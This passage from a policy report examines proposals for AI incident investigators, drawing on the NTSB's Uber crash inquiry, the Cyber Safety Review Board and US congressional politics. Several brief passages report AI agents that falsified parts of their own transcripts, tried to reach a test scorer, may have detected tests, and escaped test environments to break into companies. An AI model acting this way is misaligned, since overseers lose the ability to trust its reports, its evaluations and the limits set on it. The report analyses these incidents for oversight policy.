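A senior American official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. But AISI had tested Astra before its public release earlier that month, so the policy either had exceptions or allowed testing once the Americans had finished. British ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had dropped the request, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, he gave some of the credit to a recent summit of ministers and technology executives with King Charles. Asked whether the access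 would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The report that the block had ended came nineteen days after the September releases. For an institute that tests models before release, such a delay means a late warning. In the hospital case, the same delay would have left an investigator only eleven of the thirty days before the broker deleted the transcript.

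British legislation could solve only part of this problem. Parliament could give an investigator the power to demand a model from Anthropic's London office, but American export controls might make it illegal for the company to comply. Even an inquiry into AISI's own tests could face the same obstacle. The institute has the transcripts, but repeating the tests would require access to Mythos 5 with its filters off, and therefore Anthropic's consent and perhaps the US government's.

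### The international network

The institutes already have an international network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In 2025 several members jointly tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking, mainly to improve their testing methods. Later that year the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It compares ways of testing models, but has no investigators and no right to demand evidence.

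Each institute can use only the powers it has at home. Among the founding members, the Commission can compel a developer to hand over records about a general-purpose model, but AISI and CAISI have to ask. To investigate jointly, members would need national laws that let an institute or investigator collect evidence for a foreign counterpart, as aviation authorities do. For the July incident, AISI would have supplied its transcripts and staff messages, and an American body would have collected Anthropic's and OpenAI's training records. GitHub, where much of the activity took place, would have supplied its account logs.

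Members would also need a secure way to share the evidence. A hacking agent's transcripts may contain a working attack and the names of its targets. Close intelligence allies such as Britain, Australia, Canada and the United States have channels for secret material, but other members may not have access to them. It might be easier for investigators to visit, search the evidence on the developer's or the host institute's computers, and take home only their results. The host government would still have to let them in, and after September 2026 Britain could not assume that it would.

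The network's members should find it easier to agree on methods, since they already work on them together, but an investigation raises questions that a test does not. AISI counted 19 actions but stressed that they were not separate incidents and that most came from one agent's sustained effort. Another institute might have recorded one incident, or ten if it counted each run separately. The members would have to agree on how to count incidents, how many reruns to do and how far to trust an AI system that reads the transcripts.

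China is not a member. *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, a short unsigned paper, suggests that the two governments separately report serious incidents to each other within 48 hours. Reports would be voluntary and confidential, and would go through national institutions such as CAISI and its Chinese counterpart. A group of developers from both countries would review them, so companies would be reviewing one another's incidents and sometimes their own. The system would cover only incidents that kill or seriously harm more than one person, cost more than $200,000 or disrupt critical infrastructure for over an hour, so AISI's July incident would not have qualified.

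## How existing investigators have handled software and AI failures

Several investigators have already dealt with failures of complex software. The NTSB investigated a self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian. The US Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) reviewed three sets of cyber incidents before it lost all its members. Dutch and Finnish investigators, who usually deal with physical accidents, have also investigated computer break-ins. These bodies had very different legal powers.

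### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car belonged to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), which was testing its self-driving software on public roads. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

The NTSB began its investigation the next day, with Uber, Volvo and Arizona's transport department as parties. Uber supplied the data from the whole trip and, at the investigators' request, a playback of what the sensors had detected. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds before the crash from this material.

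| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
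| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The car was slowing slightly towards the end because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

The sensors detected the woman in good time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It discarded her earlier positions whenever her classification changed, so it kept treating a person crossing the road as an object that had just appeared. It predicted that unknown objects would stay still and that vehicles and bicycles would generally follow their lane. The software planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible.

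Uber's engineers had worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that did not exist, so they programmed a one-second delay, called "action suppression", during which the software held off braking while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The software did not warn the operator of the delay. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow down gently. In Tempe the alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

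Removing the delay alone would have helped little, because Uber had also limited how quickly the braking force could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed. At that rate, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted braking of 7 metres per second squared, but it was only 1.2 seconds from impact. On a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, braking at once would have reduced the impact speed to between 31 and 35 mph. With the limit of 20 metres per second cubed that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 22 mph, which pedestrians are far more likely to survive. The software needed to predict her path earlier to avoid hitting her.

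The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. With Volvo's system on, the simulated car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. However, Volvo ran this simulation itself and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly.

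### The operator and the company

The operator told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been attending to the tablet used to record notes about the drive. But data that police obtained from streaming services showed that her account had been playing a television show throughout the trip, and the tablet had logged no interaction around the time of the crash. Investigators of an AI incident would likewise need to compare what staff remember with what the systems recorded.

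The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also explained why Uber relied on a single operator. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car had carried two people. Uber removed the second to run more cars, reasoning that a new tablet made note-taking simple enough for the driver to do alone. The operator had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB calls the resulting loss of attention "automation complacency", and found that Uber had not done enough to counter it.

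Uber had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely looked at the footage. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, dismissed nine and retrained the rest. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash. Uber's self-driving unit had over 1,000 employees but no safety division or formal safety plan. Its head of operations also did the work of a safety manager. The NTSB listed these failings as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

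In 2019, prosecutors decided they had no basis for charging Uber with a crime over the same crash. They later charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. A criminal case against one employee could not have required Uber to change how it supervised the others.

The NTSB traced Uber's failings through training records, disciplinary records and interviews. An investigator could look in similar records to learn why OpenAI's June test run continued after an alarm.

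### Uber changed its tests, but the regulator declined to act

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission a week later. When testing resumed in December 2018, the cars stayed below 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with two people in each. A camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber had removed the braking delay, worked with Volvo so that both safety systems could run together, and changed its software to keep an object's path history when reclassifying it. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the woman.

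These repairs came eleven months before the NTSB's final report, which took twenty months. Investigators had met with Uber during the inquiry to discuss the safety problems, and Uber had also commissioned an outside review. By the time the report appeared, its technical findings were mostly about software that Uber had replaced. A report on an AI model would probably be out of date too, because developers release new models so often. Early meetings with the developer may therefore be as important as the final report, as long as the investigator publishes urgent findings that other developers need.

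The board asked Uber to finish introducing a safety management system, a formal process for finding and controlling risks. Uber expected this to take four to five years, but about a year after the report it agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, a competitor.

Most of the other recommendations concerned rules for testing. The NTSB wanted the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets American vehicle safety standards, to make companies submit a safety self-assessment before they tested self-driving systems on public roads. NHTSA would then check whether each company's plan had adequate safeguards. NHTSA (2020) declined in March to require the self-assessments. It argued that developers had not agreed on how to judge such information and that voluntary disclosure was the quickest way to achieve transparency and safety.

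NHTSA still listed both recommendations as open in June 2026, six and a half years after the NTSB made them. That list may be out of date, because it also included five recommendations the NTSB had closed in March.

Three of those five show how much an ignored recommendation can hinder a later investigation. In 2017 the NTSB asked the Department of Transportation to define what data automated cars should record about a crash, and asked NHTSA to ensure that new cars captured the data and that manufacturers reported crashes. When the two Ford BlueCruise crashes of 2024 killed three people (Associated Press, *Citing PA crash, federal safety regulators say hands-free driving doesn’t improve safety*, 2026), there was still no such requirement. In its letters on the case, the NTSB (2026) closed the 2017 recommendations as "Unacceptable Action" and replaced them with new ones.

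In the meantime, NHTSA had ordered manufacturers to report crashes involving these systems. But the NTSB found that without recorded data, manufacturers often lack the information they need to comply. The board now wants cars to notify the manufacturer automatically after a reportable crash. AI developers have the same difficulty when a customer's agent causes harm on a server the developers do not monitor.

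The Tempe investigation established causes, and the company involved made extensive changes. But the investigation's main recommendations to the federal regulator had little effect. An AI board with the same powers could expect some cooperation from a developer that had just suffered a public disaster, but it would have less influence over competitors that had not.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

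The CSRB had much weaker powers than the NTSB. President Biden ordered its creation in May 2021, and DHS launched it in February 2022. *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (Greene, 2025) describes it as an advisory body loosely modelled on the NTSB. CISA managed and funded it, according to MeriTalk. Its members kept their regular jobs in government and industry. It could not issue subpoenas, so it relied on companies to answer its questions. In 2023, DHS asked Congress to give it that power, without success.

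The administration chose the board's cases. Biden had ordered the board to begin with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers got into federal agencies through a routine software update. The administration assigned it a different case, and it never reviewed SolarWinds. Under the ROOT CAUSE Act, the members rather than the administration would decide whether to open each case, by majority vote.

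The board's first review concerned Log4j, a free software component that programs use to keep logs. In December 2021 the public learned of a flaw that let attackers take control of many of the computers running it. The board spoke to nearly 80 organisations and individuals and reported in July 2022, five months after its launch. It found that many organisations did not know where they used Log4j, and predicted that vulnerable copies would remain in use for a decade or longer. Its 19 recommendations included better inventories of software components and more support for the volunteers who maintain free software. There was no single company to hold responsible, and no regulator could carry out all the recommendations.

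The second review, which took about eight months, covered Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers that included teenagers. They had broken into large technology companies with simple methods, such as persuading a phone company to transfer an employee's number to a phone they controlled, which let them receive the login codes that the employer sent by text message. The board recommended that companies stop relying on text messages for login codes and that regulators make phone numbers harder to hijack. In November 2023, three months after the report, the Federal Communications Commission adopted rules against fraudulent transfers. It had first proposed them in 2021, so the board deserves at most part of the credit.

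The third review was the most critical. In 2023 hackers linked to China read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary, through Microsoft's Exchange Online service. They forged logins with a Microsoft signing key from 2016 that they had obtained. In April 2024, after a review of just under eight months, the board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It found a series of avoidable errors, including that Microsoft had kept using an old key it should have retired. The State Department had discovered the intrusion using more detailed logs that it paid Microsoft extra for.

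Even so, the board could not establish how the hackers got the key. Microsoft considered 46 hypotheses but proved none. In September 2023 it told the public that the key had probably leaked in a file created when a system crashed, but it later found no evidence for this. It corrected the statement in March 2024, after the board repeatedly asked about it. Microsoft also said it no longer had logs that could show the theft, so a subpoena could not have recovered them.

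The board nevertheless got results from Microsoft. The company announced that part of its senior executives' pay would depend on security, and its president, Brad Smith, told a congressional committee that it accepted responsibility for every issue in the report. Microsoft had a strong commercial reason to cooperate, because the victims included the government, one of its largest customers. AI developers now sell to governments too, but a developer that expected a damaging lawsuit might decide it was safer to say nothing.

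### Experts with other employers

The CSRB's industry members brought knowledge that the government lacked, but critics questioned whether they could fairly judge their employers' competitors and customers. According to Total Telecom, the board had 20 permanent members from the public and private sectors, including Heather Adkins, a security executive at Google, which competes with Microsoft in email and cloud services. Adkins was the board's deputy chair, but Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of CrowdStrike, stood in for her during the Microsoft review.

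Recusal deals with the most obvious conflicts of interest, but it does not help much if half the industry competes with the company under review and the other half buys its products. The NTSB's party system avoids this problem. In the Tempe case, Uber and Volvo ran the simulations, but neither had a vote on the cause. For an AI board, this system would be safer than giving seats to people from rival developers, although the board would need enough staff of its own to find the flaws in a simulation.

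### Dismissal, and no replacement so far

The CSRB's work on the Salt Typhoon attacks ended when DHS dismissed the board's members in January 2025, and it never published a report on them. According to SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*, acting secretary of homeland security Benjamine Huffman signed a memo that immediately ended all memberships of DHS advisory committees, citing a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources". Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025) reported that DHS also dismissed the members of its AI Safety and Security Board.

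*Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity* (2025), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, announced the four senators' letter in May 2025, but the board's future was still undecided that September, when Greene urged the administration to keep the idea and improve on the original set-up. On 25 November 2026 the White House announced a reorganisation of its cyber policy staff and more hiring at CISA. MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* describes no plan to revive the board, and DHS had apparently not restored it by early December. Two bills in Congress would create successors, one from Markey and a bipartisan one that DiMolfetta reported in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (2026).

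### Citrix and Helsinki

The Dutch Safety Board can investigate almost any kind of accident or disaster, so the Netherlands did not need a new agency when the board took on a software case. On 17 December 2019 the American company Citrix disclosed flaws in software that many organisations used to let staff work remotely. It offered a temporary workaround, but attackers broke into many organisations that had not yet applied it.

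The Dutch board published its report almost exactly two years later. Its chairman, Jeroen Dijsselbloem, concluded that the country had "no national structure in which all potential victims can be warned in time", according to the HSD Foundation's *Fundamental Intervention Necessary for Dutch Digital Safety* (2021). The board had examined the system for passing on warnings as well as the faulty code. An investigator of the Hugging Face breach could similarly ask why no other company that tested hacking agents had heard about the escape in May.

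The Dutch Safety Board's *Fundamental intervention is needed to ensure Dutch digital safety and security* called for a single official to oversee digital security across government, with the authority to intervene. Dutch law already provides for similar oversight of public spending. The report also recommended making larger organisations legally accountable for how they manage digital security. In 2022 the Dutch government announced that it would merge its separate cybersecurity centres for critical organisations and for other businesses, which addressed part of the problem with warnings.

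The Dutch board had less influence over software makers, most of which are foreign. When it contacted BSA, a software trade association, about the report, BSA (2022) replied that it supported the investigation's overall aim but that Citrix was not a member. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 will hold manufacturers responsible for the security of their products, with most duties starting in December 2027. The law moves in the direction the board wanted, but many others had also asked for such rules.

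In July 2025 the Dutch prosecution service had to disconnect most of its systems because of a new flaw in Citrix software. The national cybersecurity centre had warned organisations in June and early July, and the justice ministry said it had installed the recommended patches, but these did not fully remove the flaw (DutchNews.nl, 2025). The Netherlands had become better at passing on warnings, but it still depended on a foreign company for patches that worked. State C in the hospital case would be in the same position even after an excellent investigation of its own.

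Finland has also used an accident investigator for a computer break-in. Finnish law allows the government to order safety investigations of certain exceptional events that are not accidents. In 2024 it ordered the Safety Investigation Authority to investigate a data breach at the city of Helsinki's education division, which affected tens of thousands of pupils, parents and staff. The city had already said that the intruder used a flaw in a remote-access server, and that a fix for the flaw had been available. There were no known injuries, but the government could start an investigation without passing a new law. A country with a general investigator could already do the same for an AI incident, though it would have to borrow people who could read the AI system's transcripts.

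### Britain's inspectors for self-driving vehicles

Britain legislated for a specialised investigator before any serious accident required one. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors to investigate incidents involving authorised self-driving vehicles. Their purpose is to understand and reduce the risks, not to assign blame. They will have powers to enter premises, demand information and seize evidence, and obstructing them will be an offence.

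They are probably not operating yet. The government has said it aims to have the whole Act in force in the second half of 2027, although it planned to allow some pilot services earlier. If a pilot vehicle killed somebody before then, the police and existing regulators would have to investigate with their current powers.

The transport secretary will both appoint the inspectors and authorise the vehicles. Britain's air, marine and rail accident investigators also sit within the transport department and have a good reputation for independence, so this arrangement can work. But it will be harder to defend the first time inspectors conclude that a vehicle should never have been authorised.

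### What the records can tell an AI investigator

The completed cases suggest that a body without subpoena power can work quickly and still produce damaging criticism. The CSRB took between five and eight months for each review, while the investigations of the two Ford crashes took about two years. But this comparison favors the CSRB, because a panel that mainly interviews companies and reviews what they supply has less to do than one that reconstructs the last six seconds before a death.

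| Case | Power to compel evidence | Time taken | Main finding | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber crash, Tempe | Yes | 20 months | Distracted operator; inadequate safety culture | Uber rebuilt its testing; NHTSA declined to require reports |
| Ford BlueCruise crashes | Yes | About two years | Overreliance on automation; no duty to record data | New recommendations in April 2026 |
| Log4j | No | Five months | Organisations did not know where they used it | No single body responsible for the repairs |
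| Lapsus$ | No | About eight months | Simple methods defeated text-message logins | Rules against hijacking phone numbers, proposed earlier |
| Exchange Online | No | Just under eight months | Preventable; inadequate security culture | Microsoft linked executive pay to security |
| Citrix, Netherlands | Yes, within the country | About two years after disclosure | No system to warn all potential victims | Merger of cybersecurity centres |

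The Tempe case is the closest to an AI incident, but it was easier to explain than a language model's behaviour would be. Uber's engineers had written rules for what the software should do after classifying an object. Investigators could therefore see from the log that a change from "vehicle" to "bicycle" had erased the woman's path, and find the design decision responsible. A language model has no comparable list of rules for when it may use a password. Its developer trains it on many examples, and its behaviour may not result from any single design decision.

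Investigators could also rely on the car's data, because they could check Uber's data against Volvo's separate recordings of the car's movements and had no reason to suspect that the software had altered either. The agents in the Hugging Face breach, by contrast, falsified parts of some transcripts. Investigators in the earlier cases never had to work out whether the system under investigation had tampered with the evidence.

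Uber could also test its repair by replaying the woman's movements and checking whether the new software braked. OpenAI could replay the July tasks on a retrained model, but if the agents no longer tried to reach the scorer, it would still need to find out whether retraining had removed that goal or the agents had detected the test.

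## Why no such body has been adopted

By early December 2026, no group of governments had set up an international body to investigate AI incidents. Two proposals in Congress for investigative boards had not become law either, although neither board would have the power to fine a company, write a rule or stop a model's release. A Democrat proposed one, and a Republican and a Democrat jointly proposed the other. Politicians and officials have publicly stated some of the reasons. Journalists, campaigners and political opponents have inferred others, which are less certain because nobody involved has confirmed them.

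### The White House prefers a voluntary accord

President Trump has repeatedly rejected additional AI regulation, arguing that new restrictions could hold back American technology, MeriTalk reports. In June 2026 he ordered agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers can give the government access to an advanced model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order does not authorise any mandatory licence, permit or advance clearance, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

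On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court.

His stated objection hardly applies to either board. Licences and permits limit what a developer may release, whereas an investigator starts work after something has gone wrong and can only recommend changes. The administration could still object to subpoenas as a burden on companies. But it also dismissed the members of the CSRB, which had no subpoena power, so removing that power from the bill might not gain its support.

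Supporters of Markey's bill also have an answer to the accord. SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* reports that companies now largely investigate their own breaches, which critics say gives them too much control given their conflicts of interest. An outside auditor would reduce that problem without solving it, because auditors mostly check that controls exist and that staff follow them. An auditor visiting OpenAI in June could have confirmed that the company had a monitoring tool, that it raised alarms and that somebody responded. Those checks would not have answered the important question of why the people who responded let the run continue.

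When Trump released a framework in March that would stop states from regulating AI, *Senator Markey Statement on Trump Executive Order* (2026) accused him of repaying "Big Tech's campaign donations". Critics on the left make a similar charge against Democrats. Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan* describes a review of campaign finance records by The Lever, an investigative news outlet, which found that the five members of the House Democrats' AI commission had received outsized support from political groups, executives and investors linked to AI. One such group, Leading the Future, has $100 million to spend. It spent more than $8 million opposing Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, when he ran for Congress.

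Money on that scale probably makes some politicians cautious, but it explains little about why the boards have not been adopted. Two of the five commission members, Ted Lieu and Josh Gottheimer, have introduced bills that would be far harder on developers than an investigator with no power to punish.

### What the election changed

The Democrats' victory in November made it easier to get a bill through Congress, but Trump could still veto it. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, a tactic for blocking a vote. The Democrats have 56 seats, so they would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers (The Rio Times, *Who Will Chair Congress’s Key Committees*, 2026). If every member voted, that would be 67 senators and 290 representatives, so the Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House.

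MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* says Democrats may find Republican allies on particular safeguards. Senator Josh Hawley is an obvious candidate. It would be much harder to find ten more Republican senators willing to override a president of their own party.

The ROOT CAUSE Act might therefore be more likely to be signed than Markey's bill, even though the Republicans who introduced it have lost their majority. Its backers present it as help for the administration, and its board would be part of a department that the president controls. Democrats would have to decide whether an investigator with so little independence is worth having.

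They could also attach a board to a bill that Trump wants to sign. Members of both parties are trying to add restrictions on chip exports to the annual defence bill in this way, according to Lau and colleagues. This would avoid a separate veto fight over the board, although negotiators often drop such additions at the last minute.

Winning the election may also have made a board seem less urgent to Democrats. From January their committee chairs can issue subpoenas themselves, whereas Trump would nominate the first members of Markey's board if Congress created it in 2027. On election night, Markey told someone who wanted televised trials of technology executives that Congress would have to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas we’ll be printing". *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists promised inquiries into Nvidia's chip sales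 and the technology that immigration officers use, among other subjects. The expected chairs also want to examine the Epstein files and the Trump family's business dealings, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats’ Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026). A committee with that agenda may hold a morning's hearing on a failed training run but will not spend a year investigating it. Markey, who sponsors the proposal for the board, evidently sees a use for both the board and committee inquiries.

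### Rival committees

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had led a House task force on AI, said in February 2025 that he wanted a select committee on AI. He said in Axios' *Obernolte on AI, approps and more* (2025) that the existing committees were pushing back because they thought he wanted "to steal their jurisdiction away", which he denied. Almost two years later, some incoming Democratic chairs were resisting the same idea for the same reason.

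Democratic leaders have left the matter open. Hakeem Jeffries, the party's nominee for Speaker, declined in October to rule out a select panel. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen favoured a joint committee on AI, but on 1 December he lost the leadership election to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position.

Several congressional committees already have a claim to AI legislation. The ROOT CAUSE Act comes from members of the Homeland Security Committee. The House sent Gottheimer's latest AI bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Intelligence Committee. Zoe Lofgren, who expects to lead the Science Committee, has made AI one of her three legislative priorities. She told FedScoop in *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* that politics might make AI harder to legislate on than quantum computing or fusion. Democrats expect Maria Cantwell to chair the Senate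 Commerce Committee, where Markey is a member.

This rivalry can slow a bill down, because each committee that receives it can hold it up or demand changes, but it is a weaker reason for rejecting an investigative board. The quarrel so far has been over a new committee, which would take bills and witnesses from existing ones. A board would take neither, and it would give every committee a report to hold hearings on. Congress created both the NTSB and the Chemical Safety Board when its committees were no less territorial.

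In November, representatives from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, a form of cooperation that threatens nobody's jurisdiction. More than two dozen members have joined. According to Lau and colleagues, the caucus will assess the causes of AI malfunctions with help from members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence services. But a caucus cannot issue subpoenas, so it will have to rely on what those contacts choose to share.

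### Rival bills

Senators who want to act on AI incidents can choose from several bills, most of which would do something more dramatic than produce a report. Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act in October. It would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. At a Senate hearing, Hawley said "no, no, no" to proposals that would let AI companies cooperate and help write their industry's rules. In his view, liability would give them every incentive to keep their products safe.

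Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reports that Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut their models down immediately. Several AI safety groups, including ControlAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, support the bill, which would apply to systems trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, introduced with the New York Republican Mike Lawler on 10 November, would have the National Security Agency examine advanced models for 30 days before release, with a possible 30-day extension.

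Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, which concerns audits. Her new version would expand incident reporting and require audits of developers that use AI systems to help build new ones. Obernolte, her original co-author, has not agreed to the changes.

None of these bills is a substitute for an investigator, and most would work better with one. If the Department of Homeland Security shut a model down, it would need to know the cause before it could safely let the developer turn the model back on. A court would need to know how earlier break-ins happened before it could decide which precautions against hacking were reasonable, and an auditor would need to know what to look for.

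The liability bill could also make investigations harder. Murphy wants the heads of AI companies to "face prison time" for the damage their products do. If that became law, an engineer who had closed an alarm would have good reason to refuse an interview. Congress could limit this problem by combining the liability rules with a board whose findings cannot be used in court, but the two proposals are currently in separate bills with separate sponsors.

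A proposal from Mark Warner, the Virginia senator who wrote to DHS about the CSRB, seems to compete more directly. Draft text from Senator Warner's office (2026) would give the commerce secretary 90 days to set up an "Artificial Intelligence Risk Board" with the broad task of addressing AI risks. The secretary and the directors of CISA and NIST would each choose some of its members. Congress might well decide that one new AI board is enough and choose this one because officials could set it up quickly.

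The Democrats also disagree about how much to attempt. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described the party in June as split between compromise and sweeping regulation. Since the election, Yassamin Ansari of Arizona has called for a pause on advanced AI development on the first day of the new Congress. Abdul El-Sayed, newly elected to the Senate from Michigan, wants a technical agency with enforcement powers like those of the Food and Drug Administration. Compared with these proposals, a board that writes reports seems like something that can wait. But it is one of the few ideas both wings of the party could vote for without giving up anything else they want.

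### Too slow for software

In 2021, before the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) existed, Tatyana Bolton said, "The timelines alone would make a 'cyber NTSB' almost impossible." She was talking about cyberattacks in general, in R Street Institute's *Can NTSB-style oversight work for cybersecurity?*. Bolton had worked at CISA and ran the cybersecurity programme at R Street, a think tank that favours limited government. She thought the government should first have its national cyber director confirmed and make sure that everyone responding to an incident was working from the same plan.

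The United States has since appointed a national cyber director. The Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) completed each of its three reviews within about eight months, though it relied mainly on interviews and documents.

The objection that investigations take too long has more force for AI, because a developer may have replaced a model by the time the final report on it appears, just as Uber had repaired its cars before the NTSB reported on the Tempe crash. But that is a reason to publish urgent findings early. An AI board could warn other developers within weeks about a faulty type of test environment, then spend a year establishing why staff had not noticed it. Findings about staffing, alarms and supervision take longer, but they also stay relevant longer, because a company can release three new models without changing who is on call at night.

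### Ordinary engineering failures

Yann LeCun, who did not sign the scientists' letter in October, argues that the incidents of 2026 mainly reflect engineering failures. If he is right, the break-ins happened because someone connected a machine to the internet when it should have been offline, a mistake companies already know how to prevent.

The evidence partly supports him. Anthropic's models got into real companies after a misunderstanding about internet access, and OpenAI had left a way out of its test environment. But set-up errors do not fully explain why Mythos 5 misbehaved so much more often than the other models in AISI's tests.

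Even if LeCun is right, his diagnosis doesn't count against finding out which engineering failures keep happening, though it is a good argument against building a large new system of regulation around runaway machines. Most of what accident investigators find is engineering failure. In Tempe, the software lost track of a pedestrian's path. An engineer could have fixed that in an ordinary week, and investigators were useful because nobody had noticed that it needed fixing.

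The Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB), which reviewed major cyber incidents in the United States, no longer has any members. This makes it harder for the country to rely on ordinary cybersecurity agencies to handle AI incidents, though one could still argue that they should.

### An earlier plan, for cyberattacks

Governments did not take up an earlier proposal for an international body to investigate computer incidents. In June 2016, Microsoft proposed in *From Articulation to Implementation* an international body in which experts from governments and the private sector would jointly examine technical evidence to determine who was behind major cyberattacks. In February 2017, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for an independent organisation that would publish evidence tying attacks to particular states, and compared it to the IAEA.

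*Stateless Attribution* (2017), a RAND study sponsored by Microsoft, proposed a different design. Its Global Cyber Attribution Consortium would have brought together technical experts from companies and universities and specialists in law and policy. States would have had no formal representation, because RAND feared that their involvement would damage the consortium's credibility. The consortium would have investigated major cyberattacks when the victims asked and cooperated, then published its findings so that other experts could check them.

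Governments did not take up either plan, and some of their reasons are on the record. Jeremy Wright, then Britain's attorney general, said in 2018 that states had no legal obligation to disclose the information behind an attribution or to make every attribution public. France took a similar position in 2019, treating public attribution as a national decision. A government may prefer to keep quiet about an attack because it is negotiating with the attacker, and an independent body would take that choice away.

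Observers add that the best evidence often comes from spying, so a state that explained how it knew who had attacked it might lose the source. The countries with the strongest intelligence services also needed help least. In February 2018, Britain, the United States and several allies blamed Russia for the NotPetya attack without any international body. The states most likely to be accused had no reason to give such a body authority. In 2019 Microsoft and other donors supported the launch of the CyberPeace Institute, a non-profit in Geneva that helps victims and documents attacks, but it can't compel a state to hand over evidence.

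Investigating AI incidents would be easier in one respect, because it usually wouldn't require accusing a government of an attack. After most of the incidents of 2026, the developer eventually admitted that the agent was its own, and the open question was why the agent had acted as it did. An investigator might still have to accuse a government if a state hijacked a company's agent, or if an agent ran on a model that anyone can download and nobody admitted to having started it. An international agreement could exclude such cases at first and leave them to the intelligence services.

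RAND's proposed consortium excluded governments, which might have made it more credible but would also have left it dependent on victims and volunteers for all its evidence. An AI body would have to avoid this weakness, because the victim of an AI incident usually has the least informative records.

### Secrecy and distrust between states

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly in September that governments mistrust each other while they compete for an advantage in advanced technology, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. He was explaining the obstacle to his own proposed treaty, a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards.

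The American government has behaved as though it agrees with him. In June it ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. If the government will not let foreign customers use a model, it is unlikely to let foreign investigators inspect one. This is an inference from its conduct, because the United States has not publicly cited military secrecy as its reason for opposing an international investigator.

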